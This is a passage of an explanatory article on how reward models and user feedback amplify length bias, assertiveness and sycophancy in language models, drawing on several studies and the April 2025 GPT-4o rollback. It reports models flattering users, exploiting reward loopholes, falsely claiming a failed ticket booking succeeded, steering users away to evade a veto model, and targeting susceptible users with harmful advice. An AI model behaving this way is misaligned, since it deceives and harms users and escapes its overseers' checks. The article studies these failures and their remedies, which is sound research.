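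To find out why, they tracked the reward model's confidence in each comparison as it trained. It learned little from most of them. The comparisons it became confident about mostly fitted the rule that longer is better, and its confident mistakes usually came from following that rule. A reward model can easily learn to detect length, but judging accuracy takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

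The team also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. AI models judged the comparisons in place of people, and they may also favour longer responses.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias from the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with mixed results. On the WebGPT data, this removed the correlation with length but cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferences came from users' votes, it produced shorter answers that the simulated judges preferred to those from standard RLHF. So the bias can be removed if the data contains enough other information for the reward model to learn from.

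A confident tone can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They paid crowdworkers to mark factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 outputs themselves.

| Style of answer | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked |
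|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers' percentages are rough, because the 300 outputs were divided among five styles, including simple and complex language, with at most about 60 in each. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less to get wrong. Even so, the crowdworkers got the order backwards, marking cautious answers as wrong three times as often as authoritative ones.

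Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This could mean that raters favor answers that sound assertive or that good answers tend to sound that way. Either way, a reward model fitted to such ratings can learn to reward assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

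Averaging can also hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 70% of raters pick blunt answers 80% of the time, while the other 30% pick them only 10% of the time. Blunt answers then win 59% of comparisons in the pooled data, just as they would if every rater mildly preferred them. The reward model learns this mild preference, which neither group has, and training pushes the policy to be blunt with everybody. The result also depends on who gets hired. If the two groups were equal in size, blunt answers would win only 45% of the time, and training would push the policy away from bluntness.

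The numbers above are invented, but Hosking and colleagues measured real disagreement. They had several crowdworkers judge the same 200 pairs of outputs and scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. People disagreed most where checking took the most work. The scores don't separate raters by background, so we can't tell from them whether people from different groups tended to judge differently.

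Stress is another possible source of shared error. Raters who spend hours on distressing material might start to favour certain kinds of answer, and if their preferences shift in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't cancel out the error. This idea was proposed in July 2026 with a plan for testing it, but there are no results yet.

### What reward models have picked up

A reward model can weaken its raters' biases, copy them or add its own. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open-source reward model whose training data included 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. In 26% of those comparisons, the model gave the higher score to the answer the person had rejected.

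The 26% figure may overstate how often the reward model fails, because a reward model that has averaged out random errors should disagree with mistaken labels. Revel and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 judge the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 agreed with people 86% of the time where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training on the Anthropic data, but only 34% of the time where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Many of the labels that the reward model disagreed with both times may therefore have been wrong or close calls, although the two models could also share a bias.

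The same study estimated how much each feature of an answer changed the reward model's score when the other features stayed fixed. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. Before the Anthropic comparisons, eloquence had added 1.40 and harmlessness had subtracted 0.85, so in this case more human judgments reduced a superficial bias toward eloquence and corrected a serious one against harmlessness. But the reward model was still easy to sway. When the team rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's scores became more likely to disagree with people's choices.

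That reward model was old and small. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They compared each wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, and a padded correct answer, averaging 477. The one older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones picked it less often. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

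The reward models did worse with hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when Fein and colleagues began the correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Hosking and colleagues saw the same bias in crowdworkers. A policy trained on such scores would lose reward for admitting doubt.

The effect of formatting is harder to quantify. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists formatting among the biases in preference data, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. It gives no effect sizes for either. Fein and colleagues measured a related effect of layout by moving the correct option around in a list, and found differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

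They also looked for a bias towards familiar phrasing. They used ten language models to calculate how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one model compared with the rest, then checked whether the more predictable answers got higher or lower rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. One possible cause is that popular preference datasets contain many answers from the same few model families. The experiment involved no human raters, so it can't show whether people prefer phrasing they have seen before.

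Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that tracked length, hedging or position, and subtracted it. Accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point. The method didn't work for the tendency to side with the user, because the same direction also carried useful information about which answers were right.

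### Why a small bias becomes a large one

The WebGPT raters chose the shorter answer 44.3% of the time, yet the policy trained on their choices more than doubled the length of its answers. Raters' bias affects only their choices between the answers they are shown, but training searches for the answers that benefit most from that bias. If longer answers and correct answers both raise the reward, training will mostly make answers longer, because a language model can easily add words but may be unable to get a hard question right.

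Optimising against a learned reward may improve the answers up to a point. Over-optimisation begins when the predicted reward keeps rising but true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

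For the second method, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting policy's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different formula but also rose and then fell.

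Random error alone wouldn't usually cause the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any predicted improvement is real, so the true score rises more slowly than predicted but never falls. The true score falls only if the noise has a different distribution or the errors depend on the outputs themselves, as a length bonus does.

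This experiment had no rating errors, because the large model's scores were defined as the truth. The fall came entirely from the smaller models' imperfect imitation of those scores. Human raters add another source of error, the gap between what they approve of and what the designers want, which Gao and colleagues' curves don't include. More data can improve the imitation. The reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved steadily as more were added. But more data from the same biased raters doesn't bring their approval any closer to what the designers want.

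Even for the first gap, the returns are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move, measured by the divergence itself. The smaller quantity sets the limit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, but raises the limit by only about 41%. Letting the policy move much further than log M supports brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation. The law fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. It also held when the labels contained random errors, but Aouad and colleagues didn't test labels that leaned one way.

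Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same kind of curve when GPT-4 judges the results. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Collecting new labels throughout training can correct a reward model's errors about what raters want, but it doesn't correct biases in what they want. In three of the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues' policies exploited loopholes in frozen reward models. When labelling continued throughout training, the rater could mark a trick down as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation of this kind. The contractors for Pong and Breakout also kept labelling throughout, but the reward learned from their labels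 still put hitting the ball ahead of scoring because that was what they wanted.

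## Why does training on human preferences increase sycophancy?

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unwise. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people, but researchers had measured it earlier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways.

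| Test | What the user did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Said they liked or disliked a poem, argument or maths solution, then asked for comments | Comments were more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when they didn't |
| Challenge | Replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
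| Suggestion | Offered a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most |
| Mimicry | Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, though they named the right poet when asked directly |

Human feedback was a plausible cause of the sycophancy because the developers had used it to train all five assistants. But the assistants had also been through other kinds of training, and these tests couldn't separate the effects of each. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the feedback itself.

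### What raters chose

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a published Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those labels alone. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

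Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, but no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Still, the WebGPT raters' length bias was about 6 points, and training greatly amplified it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception, and the researchers kept the answer a reward model scored highest, to make it persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model preferred this sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It chose the sycophantic answer less often when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but still did so 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

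Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no reason to want flattery, so some of them were probably just persuaded by the sycophantic answers, like the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

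Optimising against Claude 2's reward model gave less clear results. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made feedback more sycophantic but reduced sycophancy on the suggestion and mimicry tests. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. Human preferences were evidently one cause, but Sharma and colleagues could not explain why the same reward model sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

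### From preference to habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Suppose raters compare an answer that endorses a user's false belief with one that corrects it, and they pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model then gives agreement 0.5 more reward, and training makes agreeing answers more common. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't create this difference in reward.

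To calculate how much more common they become, write π₀(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y before preference training, and r(y) for the answer's reward. Let β stand for the optimisation strength, which is high when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is low. The policy that best trades reward against this penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

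where Z is the average of e^{βr} over the starting policy's answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the share of answers that endorse it. The theorem is that

$$S_\beta - S_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\ e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

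with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. In words, training increases sycophancy exactly when the agreeing answers carry more weight, on average, than the correcting ones. If β is small, the weights are close to 1 + βr and the condition becomes a comparison of mean rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] > \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0]$$

Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the mean reward gap.

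Suppose a model endorses a particular false belief 30% of the time before preference training, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 2. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by e^{2 × 0.5}, about 2.72, which raises the odds to 1.16 and the rate of agreement to 54%. The table shows the results for other values of β and for cases where corrections earn more reward than agreement.

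| Optimisation strength β | Agreement earns 0.5 more | Agreement earns 0.5 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time, optimising for their preferences can produce a model that agrees 76% of the time. The same optimisation reduces sycophancy when the reward favours corrections, which could explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

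The result also depends on how often the model endorses the false belief before training. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 7% at a strength of 4. Preference training has little effect on a model that already reliably rejects the belief regardless of what the user thinks.

Picking the best of several answers follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of rewards matters. In the example, any agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the best of four answers is sycophantic unless all four are corrections. The chosen answer is therefore sycophantic 76% of the time, as before.

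Real rewards vary within each group, so the gap between the groups' average rewards can be a misleading guide to whether training increases agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than a correction's because the absurd answers' 1% win rate implies very low rewards. Very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement, but at an optimisation strength of 2, agreement would rise from 30% to 46% because training drops the absurd answers and favours the plausible ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare, very high rewards can also reverse the direction of the effect as optimisation gets stronger.

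### A penalty for agreeing

The mathematics also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where m₁ is the average weight e^{βr} of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the corrections. In the worked example λ is 0.5 at every strength, which cancels the gap and returns the rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It leaves the original 30% alone, so it is only a way to avoid adding a failure.

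Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when picking the best of several answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a penalty on sycophancy in a reward model built from readable criteria reduced sensitivity to users' stated opinions. Penalising agreement with false beliefs is harder because it requires a program that can recognise such agreement. People often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by leaving something out. A strongly optimised model would also learn whatever forms of agreement the program misses.

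### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using questions from Sharma's tests in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them. The answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

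A different model then answered the same questions, and the best of N answers was kept. As N grew, sycophancy increased where the gap was positive and decreased where it was negative. This match was likely, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and pick the answers. The useful finding is that a gap measured on answers written to specification also predicted how sycophancy would change in another model's ordinary answers. That second model also became more sycophantic when trained with reinforcement learning.

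The 30% to 40% figure is less solid than the theorem. The instruction to support the user probably made answers more encouraging and less hedged, and that alone can raise a reward model's score. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't control for length or tone. In one of their prompt types, the user also suggests the *correct* answer. If they counted those prompts, some of the positive gaps reflect a reward for being right.

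The three reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates in all three and concluded that a more sophisticated public model doesn't help by itself. Fein and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found large differences. They took questions a reward model had got right and added a user's wrong suggestion. On school mathematics, the older DeBERTa model switched to the wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 25% for one newer model with 8 billion parameters. On general knowledge, the figures were 55% and 22%. Progress has been uneven, since another new model of the same size still switched on 76% of the mathematics questions. Companies' own reward models may be better or worse than any of these.

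The theorem itself assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has neither.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because they think a supportive answer is kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and so mistake the sycophantic answer for the correct one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause makes sycophancy worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. Someone whose question contains a misconception will still hold it when rating the answers, whereas a different rater might not.

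Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by having authors and strangers rate the same answers and then training a model on each set of ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preferences, then measured the gap between how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

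| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site, voting as users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Anthropic's published comparisons | Crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the requests | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

On invalid moral claims, real users rewarded agreement far more than anyone else did, which fits the conjecture. Overall, though, crowdworkers playing the user favoured agreement slightly more than real users did, which the conjecture doesn't explain. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could account for the pattern.

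The same figures weaken the simplest case against human preferences. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and many of the clearest preferences for agreement were in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model to check, but they suggest that a reward model could still learn from such data to reward agreement when the raters were rewarding accuracy.

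### Sycophancy from earlier training

A language model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and instruction tuning, where it learns to copy example answers to requests, before anyone compares its answers. If it is already sycophantic after these stages, preference training may not be the main cause.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each training stage. The first test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user argued. The second measured agreement with users' opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured excessive support for users seeking advice, such as accepting a false premise or avoiding direct guidance. The scores below are averages over the three models.

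| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Supports the user excessively | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose by 11.7 points in the last stage of training, when automatic checks rather than preferences supplied the reward.

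This is good evidence that removing the preference stage wouldn't have fixed these models. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because models rather than people chose the answers in the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training also produced part of the instruction-tuning data. Yang and colleagues admit that this data could have passed on sycophancy learned from human preferences, and that they couldn't trace it.

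Earlier studies attributed sycophancy to different training stages, partly because they measured different behaviours. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models generally gave in much less than models with further training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models and separated two behaviours that such studies often combine: deferring to a claim that comes with the question, and abandoning an answer already given because the user objects.

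Every pretrained model already shifted its answers towards claims in the question, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. This makes sense for a system trained on human writing, where professors are more often right. Later training changed how strongly the models responded to different sources, but in the main comparisons it almost never reversed which source had more influence.

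When the user just said they didn't think an answer was right, the three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were surest of. Tülu 3 abandoned answers most often right after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, the problem increased at every stage of training.

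That seems to conflict with the high score for pretrained models in Yang's first test, but the form of the objection probably explains much of the difference. Yang's simulated users argued for other answers. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, changed about half its correct answers when the user named an alternative.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring sycophancy, which is to count how often a user's suggestion changes a model's answer. A suggestion changes the answer only if it shifts the odds by more than the answer's lead over the alternative. Later training made the models much more confident but not much more accurate, so they could change their answers less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. A falling score can therefore come from overconfidence, which also makes a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

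### Comparisons that look neutral

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preferences don't favor agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers under pressure before the preference stage and 32% after. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points in the same stage, from a starting rate of 60%, which shows how much the results depend on the questions and on how the user objects.

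Blank and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in the preference data and found none. Preferred and rejected answers endorsed the user's view about equally often. When only one of the two endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

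Presumably, training taught the model to resemble one writer and differ from the other in general, even in ways the examples never showed. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious examples made little difference. Shapira's amplification theorem could still apply, because it holds for any reward that favours agreement. But the explanation that raters introduced the bias doesn't fit, and better raters wouldn't have removed it.

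### How recent models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers' choices clearly make a large difference, though we can't tell from the study which ones. All of these models are older than the strongest available in late 2026.

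Some of the remaining sycophancy depends on the information a model has about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who welcomed it. In the human preference data, raters also favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The models may have learned this from such ratings, or from the many conversations in their pretraining text in which people avoid contradicting someone who doesn't want to hear it.

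## What goes wrong when the feedback comes from users?

Companies that run chatbots can collect ratings for free from their users. Users are in a different position from paid raters, so their ratings may not be a better guide, even though users are the people the system is supposed to help.

Users have a stake in the answers they rate. Someone who asks whether they were right to leave their brother off a guest list probably hopes to hear yes, while a hired rater has no personal stake and follows written guidelines. Users also tend to judge an answer before they have acted on it. Each user sees only their own conversation, so someone whose business idea the chatbot called brilliant can't tell that it says so to everyone.

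The chatbot can also influence the person judging it, and the conversation gives it information about them. Training on users' judgments can therefore find tricks that work on one kind of person. The chatbot usually has no information about the hired rater who scores its output. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that training on raters' judgments can therefore only find tricks that work on raters in general, unless the raters chat with the model themselves. Hostile users can also distort the signal by deliberately rewarding bad answers.

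### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

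OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User feedback can lead training to reward flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the users' signal adds 2. If the users' signal has 10% of the total weight, flattery lowers the model's overall reward by 0.7 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

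The update that added the thumbs signal also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how sycophantic the other changes would have made the model by themselves.

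OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers chatting with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy wasn't an explicit finding |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

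The company released the update despite its testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied on the same kind of evidence, including thumbs ratings. Users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in a test too. The expert testers, who judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, came closest to noticing the problem.

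After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also said it was revising how it used feedback to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI described these plans in posts from the week of the rollback, so the posts can't show how well the changes worked.

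### Training on hearts

Meta ran an experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. Two versions also had a reward for replies that users were likely to mark with a heart emoji, as predicted by a separate reward model trained on a million past replies. The team then tested each version with real users, on at least a million prompts.

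| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Rewarding hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

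This is an added failure, since the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Needless goodbyes are mostly a nuisance, but the same reward also affected safety. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart in response to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both heart-trained versions, although the paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

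Hearts are also rare. Users gave them to about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase is a rise from roughly 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. The reward came from a small and unusual sample of conversations, in which companionship, recommendations and personal writing were especially common.

### Two users in a hundred

The hearts changed how the model behaved toward users in general. Williams and colleagues examined whether training could also teach a model to pick out the users who are easiest to exploit. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

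In the first experiments, every simulated user would reward harmful behaviour. The model learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

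Not every real user would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so in a second set of experiments on therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which hinted that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to tell the groups apart without the hint about gullibility.

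A simplified calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of responsible ones. A model that always replies responsibly gets 98% approval, and one that gives harmful replies only to the susceptible users gets 100%. If the model identifies every susceptible user, targeting them raises average approval as long as fewer than about 2% of the other users also get harmful replies, and a company watching that average would see only an improvement. The smaller the susceptible group, the more reliably the model has to recognise its members.

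The team tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training. This data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the total. But it did make the models look safer on public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced harm, though no version of the veto was clearly best. With ticket bookings, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. The veto model was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour.

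Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This makes sense if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users, since a general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger it. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal that user approval had shaped the advice.

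Simulation can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. In one setting, users who carried out a harmful act had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. Real users also don't come with a written description of their character, although a chatbot with memory may build up something similar. The experiments do show that if such users exist and the model can recognise them, ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted harm without anyone intending it. The same kinds of harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards.

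### Do people reward flattery?

Experiments have tested how people rate a system that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, endorsed what a user had done. The tests ran from March to August 2025. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed them in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

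The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". News reports differ on whether this means 49 percent or 49 percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives it as a percentage in the text but as percentage points in a chart caption.

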